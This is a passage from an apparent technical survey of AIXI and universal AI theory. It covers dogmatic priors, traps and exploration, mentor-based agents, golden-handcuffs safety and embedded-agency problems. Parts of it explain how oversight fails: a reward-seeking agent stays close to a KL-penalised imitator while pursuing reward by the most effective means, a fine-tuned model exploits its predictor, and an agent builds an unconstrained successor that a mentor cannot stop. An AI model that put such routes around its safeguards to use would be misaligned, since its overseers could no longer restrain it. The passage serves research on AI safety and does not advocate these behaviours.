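But the objection now concerns the observer's information instead of the choice of language, which is an improvement. What an observer has access to is largely a matter of fact, and the observer can't choose it at will, whereas no evidence could settle which language is truly simple. The theorem also sensibly limits how much two observers can disagree. It implies that one can outpredict the other only by as many bits as its background information provides about the data that the other's does not. The advice to give the learner all available information, including information that seems irrelevant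 to the problem, now has some content, though Sterkenburg found it empty.

Once *q* is settled, a learner can still use it in more than one way. Suppose the background is a record of *n* zeros. If a learner has predicted those zeros one by one, its probability for a 1 goes to zero as *n* grows. A learner that starts fresh with the same record on its oracle tape keeps some minimum probability for a 1, however long the record, because it has to compete with other predictors whose scores start only at that point. Starting fresh gives a separate bound for each new task, while learning continuously gives a smaller total loss over all of them.

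The paper claims only that no accessible method will predict much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict well. It also proves a bound of the older kind for a computable world, where the expected excess loss is at most the complexity of the world given *q*. It treats this bound as weak because an observer's knowledge limits which rivals the observer can write, but not how complex the world is. Its answer to No Free Lunch therefore relies on the comparative claim and on the assumption that all physical processes, including engineers, are computable. Neth's dilemma also remains, because $M^q$ is as incomputable as its predecessor. Whether trained neural networks come close to $M^q$ is an empirical question.

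All these bounds are for log loss, which allows a learner to hedge. If the learner must instead name the next symbol and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction produces an incomputable sequence on which the best guess from $M^q$ is wrong every time. One of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, though neither contains any information about it, so the regret theorem fails for this way of scoring. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally and leave a more general bound to future work. An agent that acts must also commit to one choice at a time, and a bad reference machine can cause it harm that later data cannot undo.

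## The case that a rich class is not enough for an agent that acts

The guarantees for prediction cover only the percepts that arrive, and for an agent those depend on its own actions. AIXI learns to foresee the results of what it does, but it can stay wrong forever about what would happen if it acted differently. Theorists call this on-policy convergence. Let $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ be the reward that an agent following policy π can expect after history *h* in environment ν, discounted over time and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If AIXI follows π in the true environment μ, then with probability one

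$$V_\xi^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h) \to 0$$

as the history grows. Leike and Hutter point out that this convergence does not generally extend to actions AIXI never takes. No percept tests its forecasts about them.

### A false belief that no evidence reaches

Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one, which it pulls out of habit, pays 0.2 in every cycle. The right one would pay 1 in every cycle. But the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis on which a single pull of the right lever brings a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. The remaining weight of 0.1 is on the truth. Staying with the left lever is worth 0.2 per cycle, while switching looks worth

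$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict 0.2 for the left lever, so the weights remain at 0.9 and 0.1. After a million cycles, the agent has predicted every reward correctly and has missed out on 800,000 units of reward.

A longer lifetime does not help justify testing the right lever. In the earlier example with two levers, a failed test lost one cycle's reward, so a single further cycle was enough to justify it. Here the right lever might lead to a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward. The possible loss grows with the agent's lifetime just as fast as the possible gain, and the agent will test the right lever only if the weight on the trap is below 0.8.

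### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice of reference machine can bias AIXI in this way toward any computable policy. Take a computable policy π (for example, "do nothing"), a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. They construct a second universal mixture, ξ′, which they call a dogmatic prior. Under ξ′, π's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward under ξ is more than ε.

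The construction adds a single environment ν. As long as the agent obeys π, ν produces percepts exactly as ξ would, and from the first disobedient action onwards it pays 0. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It is still universal, because every program keeps a positive weight through ξ. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Obeying π is worth whatever ξ expects it to earn, which is more than ε. Disobeying earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most

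$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

The agent can break away only once its prospects under π are already very poor.

Such a prior would do little harm in pure prediction. Since ξ has a weight of ε/2 in the new mixture, the extra log loss on any sequence of percepts is at most $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$, which is less than eight bits when ε is 0.01. But an acting agent with the same prior might never explore.

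AIXI can also fail at ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, and a prior that is dogmatic about this policy makes AIXI do worse than random guessing. In a choice among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. An agent that cares only about the current cycle avoids this problem because the prospect of future punishment doesn't affect its choices. With this short horizon, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences.

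Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a lifetime of *m* cycles. Each program for the universal machine that defines this prior begins with *m* extra bits, which scramble the agent's first *m* actions before the rest of the program reads them. Averaged over all values of these bits, the predicted percepts no longer depend on the actions, so AIXI expects the same reward whichever actions it takes.

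### What this does to AIXI's claims of optimality

The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and there is a universal prior under which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest. One can also make a given AIXI score badly by putting nearly all of the measure's weight on a world where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever.

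Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all programs. To compare a policy π with any other policy, they take a history at which the two choose different actions. One program in the class reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. This program is computable even when π is not, because it has to store only one of π's actions. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so π is Pareto optimal.

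The richness of the class causes the problem here, because a class that contains every program includes a world suited to each policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Which classes an agent can learn

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But AIXI can also fall short in the long run. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment of the class, its expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from its current position. In the strong version the gap goes to zero, and in the weak version only its average over time does. AIXI's prior determines how much it explores, and it may stop exploring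 too soon.

For some smaller classes the outlook is much better. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy succeeds in the long run throughout a class, then so does the policy that is optimal for a Bayesian mixture over that class. One version of the argument is short. Let *V* now be the expected average reward per cycle over a lifetime of *m* cycles, and let $V_\nu^*$ be the best possible average in environment ν. Suppose that for some policy $\tilde\pi$ the gap $V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}$ goes to zero in every ν as *m* grows. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ maximises the weighted sum of the values, so

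$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big) \;\to\; 0$$

The gaps on the left are nonnegative and every weight is positive, so each gap must also go to zero. The theorem covers, for example, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, and a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent will find the best policy whatever its prior.

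The class of all programs does not meet the theorem's condition. It contains two worlds, both with very short programs, in which the first action determines all the rewards. In one, "left" brings a reward of 1 forever and "right" brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability *p* falls short of the best possible reward by $1-p$ in the first world and by *p* in the second, so it falls short by at least one half in one of them, however long it runs.

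An extra hypothesis can therefore harm an acting agent more than it harms a predictor. For a predictor, adding new hypotheses can raise the regret bound for the old ones by as little as one bit. In the two-lever example, adding the trap hypothesis kept the agent from ever pulling the better lever, even though no trap existed.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, starts from this problem. She calls a class learnable if a single, sufficiently patient policy does nearly as well in every member of the class as an agent that knew from the start which member was real. She argues that theorists should look for classes that are both rich and learnable. If a class is not learnable, no amount of experience can ensure good results in every member, and an agent's success depends partly on whether its prior favoured the right ones.

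But a learnable class has to leave out many programs, which makes it more likely that the true world is missing too. Kosoy's response, developed with Alexander Appel, is infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each such hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that can agree about some percepts and differ in every possible way about the rest. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set.

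Suppose a light always flashes on even-numbered cycles, while on odd-numbered cycles it follows a process too complex for any hypothesis in the class to describe. In each cycle the agent may bet on the light, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. No ordinary hypothesis in the class is true, but the set of all distributions under which the light flashes on even cycles contains the true one. In the worst case over this set, a bet on an odd cycle has an expected value of at most 0, so the agent can decline those bets and win all the others, for an average of 0.5 per cycle. In general, if one of the sets contains the true world and the agent can learn the class of sets, it will eventually earn about as much as that set guarantees.

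This guarantee is useful for a learner whose world is more complex than any of its hypotheses, but it is only as strong as the narrowest set that contains the truth. It also does not remove traps. An agent that plans for the worst case will never pull the right lever if its set includes the world where doing so is fatal.

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, does not consider the failure to explore a defect. He argues that if an agent has reason to think an action is nine times as likely to ruin it as to help, avoiding that action is rational. He treats the choice of reference machine as background knowledge, and expects an agent with bad background knowledge to make bad choices. He adds that AIXI's predictions still improve with any history it receives, so its designers can correct a false belief by supplying the right data instead of relying on the agent to experiment.

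The reply is right that an agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should stay with the left lever. But this leaves open where the weights came from, and the dogmatic prior shows that they may reflect only an arbitrary choice of machine. The suggestion about data is more promising. A single record of someone pulling the right lever and receiving 1 would refute the trap hypothesis, though someone would have to risk pulling it first.

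### Making the agent explore

A more direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would under Bayesian planning. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The weight of the true hypothesis does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying the best policy. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, the total reward the agent loses relative to the best policy grows more slowly than time.

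The agent with two levers would draw the true hypothesis with probability 0.1 each time, so on average it would discover the better lever on the tenth draw. But it would behave the same way if the trap were real, and its chance of surviving 50 draws would then be $0.9^{50}$, or about half a per cent.

Other methods explore when the agent expects to learn something. BayesExp follows AIXI's policy except during bursts of exploration, which begin whenever the expected gain in information exceeds a slowly falling threshold. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, at least if its planning horizon is bounded. Simpler methods fail in a class this large. For example, an agent that takes a random action with probability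 1/*t* in cycle *t* may miss a feature that appears only at ever longer intervals.

Asymptotic optimality did not predict performance in the first experiments to compare these agents. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, placed them in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 in each cycle. Thompson sampling usually did worse than a Bayesian planner of AIXI's type. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so whenever Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six steps away, it could not find a useful plan. The gap narrowed when the agents had equal computing time and could plan ten steps ahead.

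The same experiments varied the hypothesis class. The narrower class fixed the layout of the maze and left open only which tile held the dispenser, which gave the Bayesian planner 100 hypotheses. The wider class left open what each tile contained, and so also the walls and the number, position and payout of the dispensers. Even a six-by-six grid with two types of tile allows about 70 billion mazes, too many to list, so Aslanides and colleagues modelled each tile separately.

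The planner explored much more of the maze with the wider class and earned significantly more reward. With the narrow class, it became certain about the whole maze as soon as it found a dispenser, and it stayed there. With the wide class, it still had more to learn and sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one. With either class, it had effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a larger maze, the planner with the wide class settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

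So a richer class can fix premature certainty, at least in a maze where the worst mistake loses the agent ten points. These experiments had no traps, and the model classes were tiny compared with the class of all programs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of richness, because the richer class had more built-in knowledge of how such mazes work.

### Why enough exploration invites disaster

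Asymptotic optimality may be a bad goal in a dangerous world. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the true world brings near-maximal reward forever, and prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance.

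The reason is that, for any sequence of actions the agent has not tried in some situation, a class containing every program includes a world that fits all the agent's experience so far and in which that sequence leads to near-maximal reward. An agent that must succeed in that world too has to try the sequence. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation. They note that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent that cannot reach any destructive state must have lost much of its ordinary power to act.

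Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once an agent is in a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter had already noticed that an agent could achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into traps, and that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

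An agent that gives weight to every program must therefore either trust its prior about what is too dangerous to test, and risk being wrong forever, or test everything and expect to be ruined. Most reinforcement learning research avoids this choice by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Learning from a mentor

Another solution is to let someone else explore. Mentee, the agent in the 2020 paper, explores only by handing control to a mentor who already knows how to stay safe. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove similar results for an agent that plans for one episode at a time and defers to a human for whole episodes. The probability that it defers is proportional to the information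 it expects to gain about the world and about the human's policy. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so these probabilities must shrink.

The proofs in the 2021 paper assume that the agent's classes contain both the true world and the mentor's true policy. More importantly, to succeed, these agents need only approach the mentor's policy, not the best possible one, so they can safely ignore a hidden paradise that the mentor would never look for.

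If a mentor is not always available, one might train a predictor to imitate the mentor and then keep the agent close to the imitation. Developers of language models commonly do something like this when they train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the original predictor's. They usually measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected evidence, in bits, that an observer would gain from the actions for the new policy having chosen them rather than the old one.

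Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this safeguard is weak when the imitator is a Bayesian with a universal prior. Take any hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, and any simple event *E* that has never happened. The class also contains a variant that agrees with the hypothesis until *E* happens and from then on pursues reward by the most effective means. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Both have predicted the mentor's past actions equally well, so it still has that share when *E* finally occurs. An agent that starts to pursue near-maximal reward at that moment therefore departs from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over the rest of its life, where

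$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

Here $K(U)$ is the complexity of the agent's utility function, which may be as simple as a sum of rewards, and $K(E)$ is the complexity of the event. The third term is the complexity of a single number, the target value *v* multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to the history. The constant *d* is small. None of these terms depends on whether the mentor would ever have behaved this way.

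More demonstrations barely help. As more events occur, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Training also makes the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the mentor does, but need not make it rule out what the mentor would never do. If the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action the mentor never takes, the imitation is still excellent by the usual measures. Yet an agent that copies the imitator exactly, including that small probability, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the mentor.

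The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether trained models behave similarly. They fine-tuned a language model with rewards while penalising departures from Mixtral-8x7B, a predictor then close to the state of the art. The fine-tuned agent exploited the predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. This supports part of the argument, but they acknowledge that it does not confirm that the most dangerous policies are simple in practice. They suggest instead using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It has good theoretical guarantees but is intractable, so they could not test it.

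### Pessimism and golden handcuffs

Pessimism is another way to handle what an agent does not know. Cohen and Hutter proposed an agent in 2020 that judges its plans by the worst of several plausible world models and sometimes defers to a mentor. Pessimism would only make the agent with two levers favor the left one more, so any improvement has to come from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, offer a simpler version with stronger guarantees. Their agent is an ordinary Bayesian with AIXI's universal class, except that its hypotheses also allow a reward of −*L*, for some large *L*, while the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and, as far as it knows, risks receiving −*L*.

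The agent follows AIXI's policy except in two situations. It sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while so that it can learn, and the probability of this falls over time. It also defers to a mentor whenever its own expected future reward drops to −1 or below.

The safety proof puts the mechanism behind the dogmatic prior to good use. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the length *k* of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly then. For any world model that fits the past, the class also contains a version that pays −*L* forever once this program halts. The past provides no evidence against that version, so worlds of this kind have a combined weight of at least $c \cdot 2^{-k}$, where *c* is a fixed constant. The best the agent can expect is then

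$$1 - (L+1)\,c\,2^{-k}$$

If *L* is large enough, this is below −1 and a mentor takes over. So for any event *E* that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, the agent's own planning will never be the first to trigger *E* if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where *C* is another constant. If *E* is a catastrophe that no mentor would ever cause, the agent will never cause it either.

This caution does not stop the agent from learning. In the first *T* cycles, it falls noticeably short of its best mentor in only about $T^{2/3}$ of them, provided the true world is in its class. There is also a finite limit on how often it has to defer for safety. With a discount factor of γ and a prior weight of $w(\mu)$ on the true world, the expected number of such cycles is at most

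$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

That limit can be enormous, because the required *L* doubles with each additional bit of the event's complexity. To guard against an event for which $K(E)+C$ is 20, *L* must be about a million. If γ is 0.99 and the true world has a program of 100 bits, the limit is then about seven billion cycles. The agent may need far fewer cycles in practice, but nobody has yet tested it. The agent is as incomputable as AIXI, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any setting of *L* makes both safety and performance acceptable.

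The agent also cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. If an achievement is simple to describe but beyond every mentor's ability, the agent's own planning will avoid it just as it avoids a catastrophe. More adventurous mentors would widen the agent's range, but the safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors. The agent might also build a successor without these constraints, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

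## The case that the class leaves out the learner itself

A trap can deprive an agent of all future reward, but in every example so far the trapped agent kept choosing actions. A real agent can also lose the ability to choose, if something crushes the computer it runs on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, argue that AIXI's hypothesis class, though vast, contains no hypothesis in which this happens, because every hypothesis puts the agent outside the world.

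Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the complaint with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can directly alter his brain. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her decisions are among the events in it. AIXI describes agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic. They describe AIXI's picture of its environment as a world with a slot for the agent.

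Orseau and Ring (2012) had already warned, in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something could alter its memory or processor.

### What the missing hypotheses would say

A program in AIXI's class can describe the agent's body in detail. In Hutter's account, a complete theory includes a rule for extracting an observer's percepts from a simulated universe, so a program may simulate a camera at a particular place in a room and predict darkness when someone covers the lens. But the program reads the agent's actions from the action tape instead of deriving them from the simulation. If the simulated room also contains the computer that runs the agent, the program can simulate that computer being crushed and still read the next action from the tape.

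Nate Soares of MIRI goes further in the technical report announced in *New report* (2015), where he poses the problem of using sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes) the agent". His colleague Rob Bensinger had suggested that an agent might separate what it knows about itself by introspection, its theories of the physical universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. A robot's bridging hypothesis might be that the number its program reads as brightness is a voltage on one chip, and that its choices are voltages on another. Ordinary physics then implies that smashing the second chip with a hammer would end the robot's choices.

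Demski and Garrabrant are not sure this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way. Orseau and Ring went further and removed the boundary. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think this model captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

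### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot running a close approximation of AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It works out what percepts are predicted by each program that fits its history. When it plans, it always assumes that it will respond to every later percept with the best available action, even after the impact. So however much it knows about anvils and circuits, it cannot conclude that the impact will stop it from choosing actions. It treats dropping the anvil like any other experiment, which it will perform if it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

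AIXI can assign its own death a nonzero probability, although critics sometimes make the stronger claim that it cannot. The class includes programs that stop producing output, and one can interpret this silence as death and count every missing cycle as zero reward. Suppose the agent starts with equal weight on a safe world and on a world that has a 10% chance of going silent in each cycle. If the agent survives 50 cycles, the weight of the second world is $0.9^{50}$ times that of the first, or about half a per cent. The agent grows more confident that it will survive, but only under the conditions it has already experienced. For example, a program that goes silent when an anvil falls loses no weight from 50 cycles without anvils.

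AIXI can therefore expect its percepts to end, but it cannot work out when from facts about its own hardware. Whether it treats that end as good or bad depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. The end of percepts is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if the designers subtract 1 from every reward, a change that ordinarily makes no difference to a planner's choices.

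Wyeth (2025) answers in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that an agent can learn the danger from milder damage. He considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. He agrees that AIXI itself would never learn to stay out of those rooms. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions rather than predicting them.

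He and Hutter therefore changed what the agent treats as its past actions. Suppose the robot chooses "left" in a radioactive room, but a flipped bit sends it right, into a wall. AIXI's history contains "right" followed by a collision, which is what a good map of the room predicts. The modified agent, "hardened AIXI", ignores the recorded actions and recalculates from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step. Its history contains "left" followed by a collision with the wall on the right. The map alone cannot explain this, but a short explanation is that the controls fail in rooms like this one.

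Wyeth shows that if a program can describe the tampering, the hardened agent does exactly as well as an undisturbed AIXI would in a world whose rules include the tampering. So engineers could interfere gently with the robot's processor before letting it near an anvil. The programs that best predict the robot's history would then include the physics of the processor, and would also predict that the controls will never work again if the processor is crushed.

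This last step is an informal argument about which programs are short, not a theorem, and it relies on careful engineers. The agent also learns only that the body it steers can stop responding, and never that the processor does its thinking. AIXI as Hutter defined it is therefore subject to the anvil failure, unless its prior happens to lead it to avoid anvils, but a slightly different agent with the right training could plausibly avoid the failure.

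### Agents whose code others can read

Soares also devised a game that an AIXI-type robot cannot win. Two robots stand on neighbouring squares of a simulated grid, one with cargo worth \$1 and the other with cargo worth \$100. The second robot is willing to swap, but it lacks the resources to simulate the first and check whether it will keep its word. So it inspects the first eight memory registers of the other robot's machine and trades only if they hold a short program that will clearly drop the cargo on the next step.

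If AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, controls the first robot, it can choose what goes into one output register but can't control the registers that hold its own program. It will never get the \$100, however long it trains, while a tiny hand-written program gets it every time.

With that wiring, AIXItl is certain to fail. Hutter's claim that it is superior to any other agent with the same bounds on time and length therefore does not hold once the agents are inside the world they act on. But the failure is due more to the output channel than to the hypothesis class, because AIXItl could learn exactly what the second robot wants and still have no way to provide it. One could connect the output channel to the program registers, but Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl. After the agent had rewritten itself once, nobody could guarantee that it still had a world model.

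Wyeth replies that people would do no better if a doctor agreed to treat only patients whose brain scans showed some arbitrary pattern. He adds that no program computes AIXI, so it has no code to read, and the game instead tests one particular approximation of it.

In another of Soares's games, a box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large computation. If the box detects too much heat from the agent, it destroys the prizes. Soares argues that AIXI cannot work out why heavy computation would be a mistake, because it does not model its own computation as running on hardware.

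Wyeth finds this example weak. He argues that if the approximation controls which computations run, it will learn how much heat they produce, as it learns any other effect of its actions. If it does not control them, the game is unfair, though with experience it could still predict the heat. This fairly answers the charge that the agent cannot learn about heat. But it makes the choice of computations an action, and the theory does not cover how to make that choice because AIXI has unlimited computing time. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to solve the problems of limited computation directly.

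### The agent that concludes its actions do nothing

In the anvil problem, the agent never realises that a computer produces its actions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks in *AIXI and Existential Despair* what would happen if it did. He imagines an approximation of AIXI on a computer in an indestructible box, which an input wire and an output wire connect to the rest of the universe. The laws of physics are simple enough for the agent to discover. Two models then predict its percepts perfectly:

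- Model 1 simulates physics, except that it places the agent's chosen actions on the output wire.
- Model 2 simulates physics everywhere, including inside the box, and ignores the agent's chosen actions. The simulated computer works out the same outputs for itself.

Both models read the percepts off the input wire, but Model 1 must also specify where the agent's choices enter the universe. Christiano estimates that this adds about 10,000 bits, and he thinks that figure is optimistic. Like the program that includes a city around the blinking lamp, the longer model is at a permanent disadvantage, here a factor of about $2^{10{,}000}$.

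Model 2 does no harm by itself, because it predicts the same reward whatever the agent does and so adds the same amount to the value of every action. The problem is models of intermediate length. Model 3 is the same as Model 2 except that it predicts a large reward if the agent ever outputs a certain string of 19 bits. If this exception takes 100 bits to write, Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9{,}900}$, and the agent will favour outputting the string. When no reward comes, the agent turns to a similar model with a different string. Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to be completely erratic because it depends on which strange exceptions are short.

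Wyeth disputes this on two grounds in a comment on the essay. First, AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, so they need no extra length to account for them. The agent's record of its choices therefore explains its actions perfectly, and no physical explanation can be simpler. Second, an agent with full control of its actions would ignore the possibility that they have no effect, because that possibility cancels out of the calculation.

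The first reply would be decisive if Model 2 had to store a list of the agent's actions, but Model 2 computes them by simulating the machine in the box. Model 1 also still needs extra bits to specify where the free input enters the world. The second reply is right about Model 2 but does not solve the problem of Model 3. To solve it, the strange models would also have to cancel out, with a threatened punishment for every promised reward. In this example the cancellation would have to be exact to better than one part in $2^{9{,}000}$ of Model 3's weight, since a remainder of that size would still outweigh Model 1. Christiano calls such a cancellation outlandishly unlikely, but he does not prove that it fails.

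Christiano himself raises a better defence. No program can reproduce the actions of the true AIXI, so that agent has no exact Model 2. An approximation can have one but cannot check it, because it cannot fully simulate its own computer. If the agent treats each output bit it has not checked as a coin flip, Model 2 loses one bit of credibility per unchecked bit, and its 10,000-bit lead disappears after 10,000 unchecked bits. Christiano answers that a competent reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics predicts every output correctly, and that the agent might be able to watch its own circuits at work. The failure he describes therefore requires an approximation that recognises its own computation in the physics, together with strange models that do not cancel. Nobody has shown that a particular approximation meets both conditions.

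### One distribution for actions and percepts

An obvious way to remove the slot is to stop treating actions as a free input. The agent would treat the whole history, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as a single sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's mixture. Theorists had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter studied it in 2025 under the name "joint AIXI". If *h* is the history before cycle *t*, its prediction for the next percept is

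$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h a_t)\,\nu(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w(\nu \mid h a_t) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h a_t)}{\xi_{\text{joint}}(h a_t)}$$

In Joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, so the agent's own choices count as evidence about its world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, every reward is 1 and the agent presses a button with probability 0.9. In the other, every reward is 0 and the agent presses it with probability 0.1. The button does nothing. AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 whether or not it presses the button. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it does not, so it presses.

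Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It looks foolish here, but it could help an agent that meets copies of itself, because its own choice is good evidence of theirs. A known difficulty is that the theory can't evaluate an action the agent is certain it won't take. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. If an agent is certain that it will take the \$5, the expected value of taking the \$10 is zero divided by zero. A universal mixture avoids this because it gives every finite sequence a positive probability, but the resulting estimate may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects that if it went right, it would be insane and things would end badly.

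Wyeth and Hutter first show that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is a single bit and the reward copies it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the whole run of correct rewards goes to zero. This can't happen with AIXI's own mixture, which includes the copying environment and therefore dominates it.

The joint mixture also has dominance, but only over actions and percepts taken together. One hypothesis is that the actions are coin flips and the rewards copy them. Its log loss over *n* cycles is *n* bits, all from the actions, so the mixture's total loss is at most *n* bits plus a constant. If the actions are a little easier to predict than coin flips, the mixture can lose fewer than *n* bits on them, and the bound then allows it to lose the difference on the rewards.

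The positive result concerns the joint mixture after Solomonoff's rescaling, which compensates for programs that stop. If the environment is deterministic and computable, the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. Together, the two results explain the failure in the copying example. Because rescaling fixes it, the wrong reward's probability must become negligible relative to the right one's, and the missing probability must belong to programs that stop. The unrescaled mixture learns that rewards copy actions, but it repeatedly assigns substantial probability to the sequence ending.

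In the negative result, an adversary picks the actions, and the harmful sequences are incomputable. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. The positive result gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to noisy environments, though the question is open. Wyeth later wrote that on this matter "MIRI had a point". Wyeth and Hutter also describe another mixture that uses the same hypotheses but weights them only by how well they predict percepts. It dominates AIXI's own mixture, so including actions in the hypotheses is not enough to cause the failure.

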